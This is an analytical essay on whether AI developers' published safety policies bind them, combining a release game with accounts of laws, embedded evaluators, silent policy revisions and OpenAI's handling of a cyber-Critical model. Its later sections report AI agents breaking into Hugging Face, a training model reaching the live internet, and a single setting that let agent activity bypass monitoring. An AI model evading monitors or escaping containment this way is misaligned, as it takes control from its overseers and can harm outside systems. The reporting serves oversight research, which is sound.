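In the two-developer game, suppose a convincing warning would make the rival withhold. A developer that exaggerates the danger and then releases alone gets 10 instead of 5. If the rival discovers the exaggeration, both release, and the developer also loses 10 in reputation. The developer does better on average by exaggerating unless the rival has at least a one in three chance of finding out. A rival that can't check the evidence should therefore be sceptical of even an honest warning.

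Anthropic had hoped that if a model reached one of its thresholds, it could use the evidence to persuade competitors and governments to act. Anthropic reports that it was often unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, which left it with a weak case to put to the rest of the industry. An evaluator with access to several developers' models could check such evidence without any developer having to show its model to a rival, but it can't determine whether a model has passed a threshold if the tests are inconclusive.

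## What can make a published policy binding

A careless developer in the release game keeps its promise to withhold only if it expects to lose at least the 4 that it would gain by breaking it. Let *c* be the chance that somebody catches the breach and penalises it, and *F* the size of the penalty. The condition is then

*c* × *F* ≥ 4.

If outsiders catch one breach in four, for example, the penalty has to be 16.

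Very large penalties can discourage even honest developers from making promises, because developers choose whether to bind themselves, and courts and customers sometimes punish those that kept their word. A believed promise raises the developer's average payoff from 8.8 to 9.16, a gain of 0.36 per model. If the penalty is 16 and an honest developer wrongly suffers it for 3% of its models, it loses an average of 0.48 per model, which is more than the promise gains it. It would therefore rather promise nothing, even though it always meant to keep its word. Catching more breaches instead of raising the penalty avoids this problem, provided that it doesn't also produce more false accusations.

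Reputation, law, contracts, company boards and outside evaluators can raise *c* or *F*. How much each one helps depends mostly on who can trigger the penalty, what the developer gives up under the arrangement, and whether the developer can undo it.

### Reputation

Suppose a developer releases one model after another, and evaluators stop testing for good once they see it break its promise. After a finding, breaking the promise brings in 4 now but lowers the average payoff from every later model by 0.36. Let the discount factor δ be the value the developer puts on a payoff from its next model, as a fraction of the same payoff today. The lost trust is then worth

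0.36 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 0.36δ / (1 − δ),

which is at least 4 only if δ is at least 4/4.36, or 0.917. If half of breaches go unseen, the expected loss halves and δ has to be at least 4/4.18, or 0.957.

If a developer releases one model a year, a δ of 0.917 means it discounts next year's income by about 8%, and many technology companies discount future income more heavily than that. If it releases four models a year, the same δ per model allows a discount of 29% a year. But δ also has to account for the chance that the developer goes out of business or changes hands before the next model.

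The punishment also has to last longer than ten models. Evaluators' trust over ten models is worth at most 3.6 to the developer, which is too little to deter it, however patient it is. But evaluators lose a payoff of 6 for each model they stay away from, so they have a good reason to accept an apology and return early.

Reputation supports weak promises more easily than strong ones. A promise to withhold after only a quarter of findings, chosen by public draw, is worth 0.84 per model to the developer, so reputation can sustain it with δ as low as 0.826.

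The gain from a single valuable release can also exceed the value of future trust. For a developer with a δ of 0.95, future trust is worth 6.84. That is enough to outweigh a gain of 4, but not the gain of 9 that it faces when a rival is about to take its customers. Patell and Guest raise a related problem for governments. States hold each other to their promises through repeated dealings, which works only if the others will have later chances to respond. A developer that expects one model to decide the competition likewise has little reason to care whether others trust it afterwards.

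This calculation shows that trust can survive, but not that it will arise. For any δ, there is also an equilibrium in which evaluators never test and the developer never withholds. In 1989 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine found conditions that rule out such bad equilibria. In their model, one long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play once. The opponents believe there is some chance, perhaps tiny, that the player is a type that always takes the action the player would have committed to if it could. Each time the player takes that action, opponents who expected otherwise become more confident that it is this type. They can be surprised only a limited number of times, so a patient enough player gets nearly its full commitment payoff.

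The opponents must see what the player does, which is a serious difficulty for release policies because a developer can show how it treats a finding only if somebody tests its model. An evaluator that puts the chance of a careful developer below 25% doesn't test, so it never learns that its estimate was wrong. Fudenberg and Levine recognised that their result can fail in games like this, as when customers who never buy a product never discover its quality. Even with regular testing, only 16% of models produce a finding, so evaluators would have to test about six models on average to get one piece of evidence. The result also requires the player's type to stay the same.

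Anyone can in principle trigger a loss of reputation, and no developer can cancel it, but the people best able to judge a breach may depend on the company. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue between two AI safety researchers written soon after Anthropic's first policy, one participant worried that most people in the field already worked for AI companies. He wanted to object early because he expected careers and influence would soon depend on getting along with those companies.

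### What the law makes enforceable

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, turns a published policy into a legal duty for "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

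New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general again brings the case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their use of third parties, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

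The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Developers that haven't signed the code must show that they comply in some other way. Signatories with the most capable models agree to write a safety framework, follow it, and record how and why they change it. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

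None of these laws specifies when a developer must withhold a model. Under the California law, the attorney general can enforce only what a developer's framework promises, which may be to withhold a model after a finding of danger or only to weigh the risks carefully.

The American fines are also small. The smallest company the California law covers has annual revenue of $500 million and earns $1 million in about 17 hours. The European maximum is about 11 days of revenue for any company with annual revenue above roughly €500 million. Patell and Guest point out that fixed fines could become trivial if AI makes the economy much larger. A fine that grows with the company's revenue addresses this problem.

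A regulator can deter more by taking the product off the market. Rost rates accountability as strong in American regulation of AI medical devices, partly because the Food and Drug Administration can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. Withdrawing a dangerous model quickly would remove most of the developer's payoff of 10 from releasing it, so the regulator wouldn't have to work out a suitable fine.

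Even when fines are small, the law can strengthen reputation by publicly establishing that a breach took place. If lawsuits and compulsory reports let outsiders see every breach instead of half of them, the δ needed for trust would fall from 0.957 to 0.917 without any fine.

Liability for false statements covers some conduct that these duties don't. California forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. American securities law lets investors sue over materially misleading statements, so enforcement doesn't depend on the attorney general alone. A plaintiff who claims that "we will withhold a dangerous model" was a lie would have to show that the company never meant it, because a later change of mind isn't enough. "We are following our policy"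 is much easier to disprove. This kind of liability therefore works best against a developer that breaks its policy and hides the fact. It also gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague policies.

### Contracts, boards and employees

A developer could promise to compensate a large customer if the developer releases a model against its own policy. But the customer can waive the payment, and may be happy to if it wants to use the new model. Schelling saw the same weakness in the house buyer's bet. A contract is more binding if the other party gains by enforcing it, or if there are too many parties to buy off.

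Developers' contracts with testers mostly concern access. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The agreements covered joint research, testing and work on reducing risks. Access makes it more likely that someone outside the company knows about a finding, which raises *c*, but it doesn't create a penalty.

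Boards can remove the temptation to break a policy instead of punishing violations. The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a government tempted to allow inflation could do better by handing monetary policy to a central banker who disliked inflation more than the government did. In the release game, a safety committee with the careful developer's preferences would refuse to release a model after a finding, even without the threat of a fine.

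Whoever can dismiss or overrule the committee can undo the arrangement. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect its decisions from profit pressure. The same participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* complained that a large enough majority of shareholders could override the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how large. He thought the commitment had little force without that number. The number does matter, because investors who all want a release might reach a two-thirds majority but not nine-tenths.

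Employees often know about a breach before anyone else. Suppose 20 employees know that their company released a model after a finding, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them reports it, so a penalty of about 6.2 would deter the breach. If only five employees know, the chance falls to 23% and the penalty needed to deter the breach rises to almost 18. The real chances aren't independent, because each employee may wait for somebody else to speak.

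California's law forbids developers from retaliating against employees who manage severe risks and report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. A precise policy makes this protection more useful. The other participant in the dialogue wanted written policies partly because they make it easier for staff to object or blow the whistle. His colleague suggested that employees write down in advance the conditions under which they would "loudly quit", so that they don't get used to each small retreat.

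### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has roughly the access of an employee and is usually based in the developer's offices. Other industries have long used resident inspectors. Charnock and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator stations at least two at every power plant.

They describe three sources of information, which evaluators can check against each other. Evaluators can test the developer's systems directly, talk to its staff, and read internal records such as incident reports and the reasons for past release decisions. Charnock and colleagues recommend the same access as employees who do similar work, with a reason for every refusal. Most of the remaining choices run from arrangements that constrain the developer very little to ones that constrain it a lot:

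| | Least demanding | Most demanding | Recommended now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When the developer agrees to a review | Continuous | Continuous |
| Publication | Nothing | Detailed report | Detailed report at least every quarter |
| Serious concerns | No set procedure | Report to a government body | A named senior employee, then the board |

The timing of evaluations matters because a developer that can choose when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects good results. It can also prepare for a scheduled visit. Reviews triggered by an event, such as a big jump in capability, depend on the developer to report the event.

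Developers may want an exit clause, which lets them block publication of a review's findings. In the version that Charnock and colleagues discuss, the public would still learn that the review took place, when, and for what purpose. Readers could then reasonably suspect bad news, just as a regulator could if a developer withheld a test result it was known to have. A secret exit doesn't raise this suspicion, because a company that withdrew looks the same as one that never took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot in which companies had a "silent exit option". METR sent them the draft a week early without asking for their approval. But it acknowledged that it contested relatively few redactions because it wanted to preserve good relationships.

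METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The staff member found, for example, that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity bypass the monitoring. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the company Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't question the model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement.

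In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with ongoing access. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access.

Anthropic has since fulfilled much of its pledge. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, by 15 October six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic said it couldn't veto METR's findings and could demand only narrow redactions, which METR could dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get weaker terms, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

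These terms are better than the ones Anthropic first wanted. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. At OpenAI, one employee from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring of the company's agents, and METR published the results on 22 October. That review was more like the March exercise at Anthropic than the continuous access Anthropic now gives METR.

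Embedded evaluators help a release policy mainly because they can see the finding as well as the release. If they raise the share of breaches known to outsiders from 50% to 90%, the penalty needed to deter a breach falls from 8 to about 4.4. Customers, regulators or the board still have to impose that penalty by acting on what the evaluators report.

The developer can also undo the arrangement, since it invited the evaluators voluntarily and chooses who they are. Anthropic has proposed legal rules that would change this. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would require developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system of ratings and assignments would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient one.

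### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, shows that a document can describe a lot of oversight without binding anyone. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026), the companies agree in the one-page accord to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and to have an internal team check that the controls work. They also agree to have an independent outsider assess the controls and an independent board committee oversee them.

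These measures are sensible and together could raise the chance that somebody notices a breach. But Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, it doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method. The companies will meet to work out the standards themselves.

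Under the definition of accountability Rost uses, outsiders must be able to see what a company does, a competent body must be able to demand an explanation, and that body must be able to impose consequences. A board committee could do all three inside its own company if the shareholders let it, but the accord creates no body outside the company that can impose consequences. Before the accord existed, Rost judged voluntary commitments by AI companies to have the weakest design of the six arrangements he compared, and the accord does little to change that.

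It may still have an indirect effect. A company that has signed can't easily claim that outside audits are impractical, and one that falsely reports having an auditor could face the ordinary law on deception.

### The power to amend

A developer that wants to release a dangerous model can rewrite its policy first instead of breaking it. Let *A* be the developer's loss from rewriting the policy, mostly from bad publicity. The developer will choose the option with the smaller loss, so its promise holds only if *A* and *c* × *F* are both at least 4. Even a fine of 100 that a court is certain to impose won't deter the release if the developer can avoid it by amending the policy at a loss of 1.

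Every device in this section is weak because the developer can change the policy. California's law requires a developer to follow its framework and explain changes, but doesn't stop it from weakening the framework. Embedded evaluators who check a release against the weakened text will find no breach. A contract that refers to the policy "as amended" also lets the developer change what it has to do. Anthropic broke no promise when it replaced its pause clause.

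A simple remedy is to require a notice period before a weaker policy takes effect. Suppose a model loses 1 unit of value for every month its release is delayed. With four months' notice, a developer that amends its policy after a finding gains 10 − 4 − 6 = 0 from the eventual release, so it has no reason to amend.

Alternatively, the old policy could continue to apply to any model whose testing began under it. This removes the time inconsistency directly, because the evaluator chose to test relying on the old promise. The developer can still change its policy for later models, and evaluators can then decide whether those are worth testing. But someone other than the developer has to enforce the notice period or the continued use of the old policy, or the developer will amend that rule too.

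### The case for discretion

A policy written years in advance may have its thresholds in the wrong place, and a developer that can't amend it must keep applying them. So far the test in the release game has never flagged a safe model. Suppose an outdated threshold also flags 5% of all models that are safe, and the developer discovers this after the finding. Withholding each of these models lowers the developer's payoff by 10 and benefits no one.

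| What happens after a finding | Developer | Evaluator | Harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides for itself (so no test) | 8.8 | 0 | 10 |
| Developer always withholds | 8.66 | 6 | 2 |
| Developer may release if it pays 4 | 8.96 | 6 | 2 |
| Developer may release if an outsider agrees | 9.17 | 5.2 | 2.8 |

The developer now does worse with a rigid promise than with none, so it won't make one. This happens whenever the outdated threshold wrongly flags more than 3.6% of models. People who demand very rigid policies may therefore get policies that don't commit developers to anything.

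One of the researchers in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* made nearly this prediction. He distinguished a document that describes what a company expects to do from one that binds it, and thought that companies afraid of being held to their words would commit to nothing real. Anthropic's first policy left its most important safeguards for later, which he called an "IOU". The other researcher replied that a policy can both describe and bind if some sections are firm and others tentative. He also thought it mostly good that a published policy makes it harder for a company to become less safe.

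Full discretion doesn't solve the problem either, because a careless developer would claim that every finding was a false alarm, and the evaluator, expecting this, wouldn't test. The developer needs a way to act on what it learns that doesn't also let it get out of its promise.

One way to make a release policy binding is to charge the developer for exceptions. A developer with a safe model that was wrongly flagged gains 10 by releasing it, while a careless developer with a dangerous model gains only 4. A fee of 4 therefore stops the dangerous release and allows the safe one, even if nobody outside the developer can tell which model is dangerous. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a similar arrangement for independent central banks, in which the government could overrule the bank but would incur a penalty, and so would do it only in unusual circumstances. The fee has to be set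 carefully, however, because competition can raise the gain from a dangerous release above it.

Outside consent requires an outsider who can tell false alarms from real ones. The last row of the table assumes one who judges 90% of cases correctly. Under that assumption, some dangerous models are released, but the evaluator still has good reason to test, and the developer does better than under any other rule in the table. An evaluator that counts only harm would be a poor choice for the outsider, as it was for a veto. A regulator or board committee that also values useful releases would be more suitable, though it would need access to the evidence.

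Thresholds can also be too lax. The same critic in the dialogue worried that a policy could turn into permission, committing outsiders to accept any model that passed a benchmark the company had learned to beat. Anthropic's proposed legal rules would initially apply to developers based on how much computing power they use. According to The Decoder, the company wants the criteria reviewed at least once a year and eventually replaced with thresholds based on capability, since building a dangerous model will probably take less computing power over time. The remedy for a lax threshold is a stricter policy, which a developer can adopt immediately even if any weakening requires notice and outside consent.

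## Whether published policies have held

A developer that wants to release a dangerous model can break its policy, weaken the policy beforehand, or decide that the model hasn't met the condition that triggers the policy's requirements. An episode therefore shows that a policy bound its developer only if the model met that condition, the required action was burdensome, and the developer took that action without first weakening the policy.

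A policy makes a developer give something up only if the developer would have acted differently without it. The careful developer in the release game would withhold a model after a finding even if it had never published a policy, so its restraint is no evidence that the policy changed its behavior.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that a policy binds a developer, and then sees the developer withhold a model. How much the outsider learns depends on how likely an unbound developer was to do the same. These numbers are invented:

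| Situation | Bound developer withholds | Unbound developer withholds | Chance that the policy binds, after seeing the model withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding is costly and nothing else favours it | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Withholding is costly, but a recent scandal favours it | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| The model wasn't ready anyway | 95% | 90% | 51% |

In the last case, the developer gives up nothing by complying, and the outsider learns almost nothing. A long clean record can be equally uninformative, because in the release game there is a 17% chance that ten tested models in a row produce no finding.

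### What developers change, and what they tell readers

Outsiders need to know how the text has changed to apply the last part of the test. Few people compare two versions of a long policy line by line, so most rely on the developer's account, such as a list of changes or an announcement. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much those accounts leave out.

Zhu collected the published versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version, which gave twelve pairs of consecutive versions to compare. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, however weakly. Tracing each commitment from the old version to the new one, and adding those that appeared only in the new one, gave 710 instances. A change counts as material only if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act,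 how strong the obligation is (as when "must" becomes "may"), what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether somebody who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change, the change is partially announced. If the account doesn't point to it at all, the change is silent. With *A*, *P* and *S* for the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, the *silent revision rate* has two forms:

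strict rate = (*P* + *S*) / (*A* + *P* + *S*)

lenient rate = *S* / (*A* + *P* + *S*).

Four of the twelve pairs are revisions by xAI, which published no account of any of them, so the rates cover the other eight. Those eight pairs contain 392 material changes, of which 140 are announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30%. The strict rate, which also counts partially announced changes, is 64%.

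| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
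| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If the 173 new commitments are also counted as material changes, that share falls to 48%. Zhu counts a change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as a weakening, and excluding these changes lowers the 75% to 70%.

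Developers were also quieter about weakenings. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were silent more often in every revision except Anthropic's first, or seven of the eight. Zhu's statistical test gives a 2% probability of a gap this large arising by chance, but it treats changes within the same revision as independent, which they are not. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would happen about 7% of the time.

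Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version dropped the number and referred to "historical rates", but in its announcement, the company described the capability levels as "sharpened". In its long explanation of why it had loosened its unilateral promises in version 3.0, Anthropic didn't mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

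None of this proves concealment. People who write a list of changes probably describe the ones they were thinking about, and Zhu draws no conclusion about intent. But whatever the motive, leaving a change unmentioned reduces the expected loss from amending a policy. In the release game, that loss has to be at least 4 to deter the careless developer. If the developer would lose 5 when people notice a weakening, but they notice only seven in ten, the expected loss is 3.5, which is too low to make the developer keep its promise.

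A redline, which marks every change in the text, removes most of this problem. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. Longer accounts don't seem to help much. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to miss less, but the pattern is weak because there are only eight revisions. Legal duties to explain revisions haven't visibly helped either. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before California's law took effect and 67% for the five completed after it.

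The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human coder. A Claude model made the first pass, Zhu checked and corrected part of it, and other runs of Claude models did all the independent checks. The agreement between runs shows that the models can apply Zhu's instructions consistently, but they may make the same mistakes, and two of the eight revisions are by Anthropic, which makes Claude. Zhu has released the materials so that others can repeat the work with human coders.

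The models also disagreed about which changes were "announced" and which were only "partially announced". On a sample of 33 changes, two of the models matched Zhu's three-way classification 76% of the time, but they matched Zhu 94% of the time on whether the account pointed to the change at all. The lenient rate of 30% depends only on that second distinction, so it is probably more reliable than the 64% rate. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments lowers the two rates to 20% and 49%.

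### Earlier promises to the White House

Outsiders can read a policy without learning whether the developer followed it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether companies had kept an earlier set of promises. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and reporting on safety.

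Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications through the end of 2024 for evidence of compliance. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%.

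Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the average was 17% according to the paper's abstract. (The results section gives 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got more than two of the three available points.)

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company has good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Suppose half of companies protect their weights properly and three in ten of those publish evidence of it. The chance that a company scoring zero protects its weights properly is still 41%, down from 50%, so outsiders learn very little from the score.

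High scores can also mislead. The companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%, but half of them got full marks because they made no models that produce either. Every company scored a point for reporting what its models can do, which a company that wants customers would do anyway. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and they suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. The scores therefore measure how far public conduct matched the promises, but don't show whether the promises changed that conduct.

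Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish, about six months after making such commitments, what they did about each one. This would reduce the number of ambiguous zeros. To learn whether a commitment had any effect, outsiders would also need to know what the company was already doing when it signed.

### How firmly the frameworks promise to stop

Safety frameworks are more specific than the White House commitments, but most leave the developer a way to avoid stopping. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores aren't surprising, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods, but a company that copied the best existing practice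 on every criterion would score 54%.

One criterion asks for a clear policy to halt development if the necessary safeguards aren't ready. No company got more than 50% on it. Four got that much, each with a different gap:

| Developer | What it promised | What weakened the promise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To halt development at Critical thresholds | Nothing about withdrawing a model already in use |
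| Anthropic (version 2.2) | To pause training of more capable models | Weaker wording about models already released |
| Meta | To stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" the harm |
| xAI | That it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system | Entirely at xAI's discretion |

The other eight companies scored 25% or less. METR had counted eight frameworks with a condition for halting development, so several of those conditions must be too weak or too vague to score well. Anthropic has since replaced the text that Stelling and colleagues scored, including the pause clause, which had never forced it to pause. That clause therefore fails the last part of the test.

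Most companies did better at describing who decides. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for their procedures for approving or rejecting a model. A clear procedure helps outsiders find out who was responsible for a decision, but it doesn't limit what the company can decide.

Stelling and colleagues scored developers' documents rather than their behaviour, and they give a case in which the two differed. xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual document for reporting them. Breaking a promise that is easy to keep is much stronger evidence of how a developer will treat harder promises than keeping one is. A developer that won't publish a document it has promised seems unlikely to give up a profitable release.

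Grok 4 also scored above the thresholds for cyberattack ability in xAI's draft framework. xAI published the final version a month later without those thresholds. A draft is a weaker promise than a finished policy, and xAI may have had other reasons for removing them, but outsiders who had planned around the draft would have been misled.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's model Astra is a better test because it reached a threshold that OpenAI had published sixteen months earlier. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has "specified" the safeguards and security standards that would be good enough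 for this level.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. The next day it announced stricter security requirements and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet them. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical. In expert tests, the model had broken out of a protected web browser and run commands on the computer underneath. In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and began releasing the model two days later.

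The model met the condition, and OpenAI acted more than three weeks before it was sure the model had met it. OpenAI deserves credit for this, since the framework requires action when a model reaches the threshold and OpenAI could have waited for more evidence.

It is harder to decide whether OpenAI took the required action. OpenAI didn't stop all development of Astra. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that some training and testing already met the new security requirements and continued, while a significant number of other tasks stayed paused. If the requirements announced on 7 August count as "specified" standards, the clause required no halt beyond the time OpenAI took to write them. If they don't count, OpenAI kept developing a possibly Critical model when the clause required it to stop, although it could reply that it had not yet confirmed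 that the model had reached the threshold. The framework doesn't define what specifying a standard involves, so outsiders can't determine which reading is correct.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already described the 2025 version as not "much of a commitment" and pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. When OpenAI did set out what the safeguards had to achieve, it declared in the same post that Astra's achieved it. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cybersecurity restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous model. However, it had not published any figures in advance to compare these results with.

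OpenAI reported that the action caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Outsiders can check these interruptions more easily than research delays, because annoyed customers will talk about them.

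Nothing OpenAI published in August or September suggests that it changed the text of the framework between its first warning about Astra and the release. But it had loosened the framework earlier. In Zhu's count, the 2025 revision weakened, removed or moved 30 commitments and strengthened two. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* summed up the old Critical level as "do not train further", whereas under the new version OpenAI could resume once it had specified its standards. That revision came more than a year before Astra, so OpenAI probably did not write it with this model in mind, but it made the promise much easier to keep. OpenAI had called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) "a living document" from the start, so it had never promised to leave the framework unchanged.

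### Separating the policy from the incident

The larger difficulty is that OpenAI had another reason to be careful, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Any developer would probably have tightened its security after that, with or without a framework. OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved in the break-in.

OpenAI's own descriptions help to partly separate the two reasons. OpenAI probably took the measures that covered all its advanced models because of the break-in. The measures that covered only Astra, and began when OpenAI judged that Astra might be Critical, are better evidence that the framework mattered.

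| What OpenAI did | What it applied to | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Frontier models in its research clusters | The break-in |
| Paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks | The latest models meant for release | Mainly the break-in |
| Monitored all training by reward and all tests that used tools | Models at least as capable as Sol | Mainly the break-in |
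| Monitored every use of the model with tools | Astra | The threshold |
| Limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities | Astra | The threshold |
| Delayed its largest training run until 28 August | Future versions of Astra | Both |

The two-week pause attracted the most attention, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI was following its policy. In August OpenAI mentioned both the break-in and Astra when explaining why it had slowed down, but in September it wrote that it had paused after the break-in to secure its training systems. The extra monitoring of Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI says it began when the company made its judgement about the threshold.

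The delay to the largest run fits the framework well, because the run would have made a possibly Critical model more capable before the safeguards were in place. The delay lasted at least three weeks after that judgement. But OpenAI would have had to secure the run's training environment after the break-in anyway, and nobody outside the company can tell how much sooner the run would have restarted if Astra had been less capable.

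Commercial interest doesn't fully explain OpenAI's actions, but it does make them less of a net sacrifice. A second break-in, by a stronger model, could have harmed OpenAI far more than losing a few weeks of research. Restricting the hacking abilities to vetted testers also protects the company from lawsuits and bad publicity. OpenAI would probably have adopted some of these measures even without a capability threshold. The framework may still have helped by giving staff a date on which they had to decide and a label, "Critical", that executives would have found awkward to ignore.

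### The September pause

OpenAI paused training again after the new safeguards failed on 20 September and a model being trained reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The Russian technology site The Geek reports in *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* that training resumed on 1 October in an isolated environment, where models practise on a stored copy of the web.

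The framework contains no rule that training must stop if a model escapes. One could derive such a rule from its requirement for safeguards during development, but OpenAI decides when the risk is low enough. Either the escape itself or public pressure is enough to explain the pause. The Geek also reports that OpenAI's models had gained unintended access to Australian government websites, and that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, had apologised for its poor response.

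The episode is better evidence about OpenAI's judgement than about its willingness to keep promises. Less than three weeks after OpenAI had declared its safeguards strong enough to release a Critical model, one of its training environments failed to contain a model. Monitoring worked much better than containment. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July break-in through the new system, which raised an alarm at a point more than 30 hours before the agents had reached Hugging Face's systems. A developer can fully follow a policy that requires "sufficient" safeguards and still fail to protect anyone if it is too optimistic about what is sufficient.

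Business Today attributes the escape to a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses, while The Geek reports that OpenAI couldn't establish the exact route and fixed several weaknesses instead. If the second account is right, OpenAI resumed training without being sure it had fixed the weakness that allowed the escape, though by then it had cut off all direct internet access.

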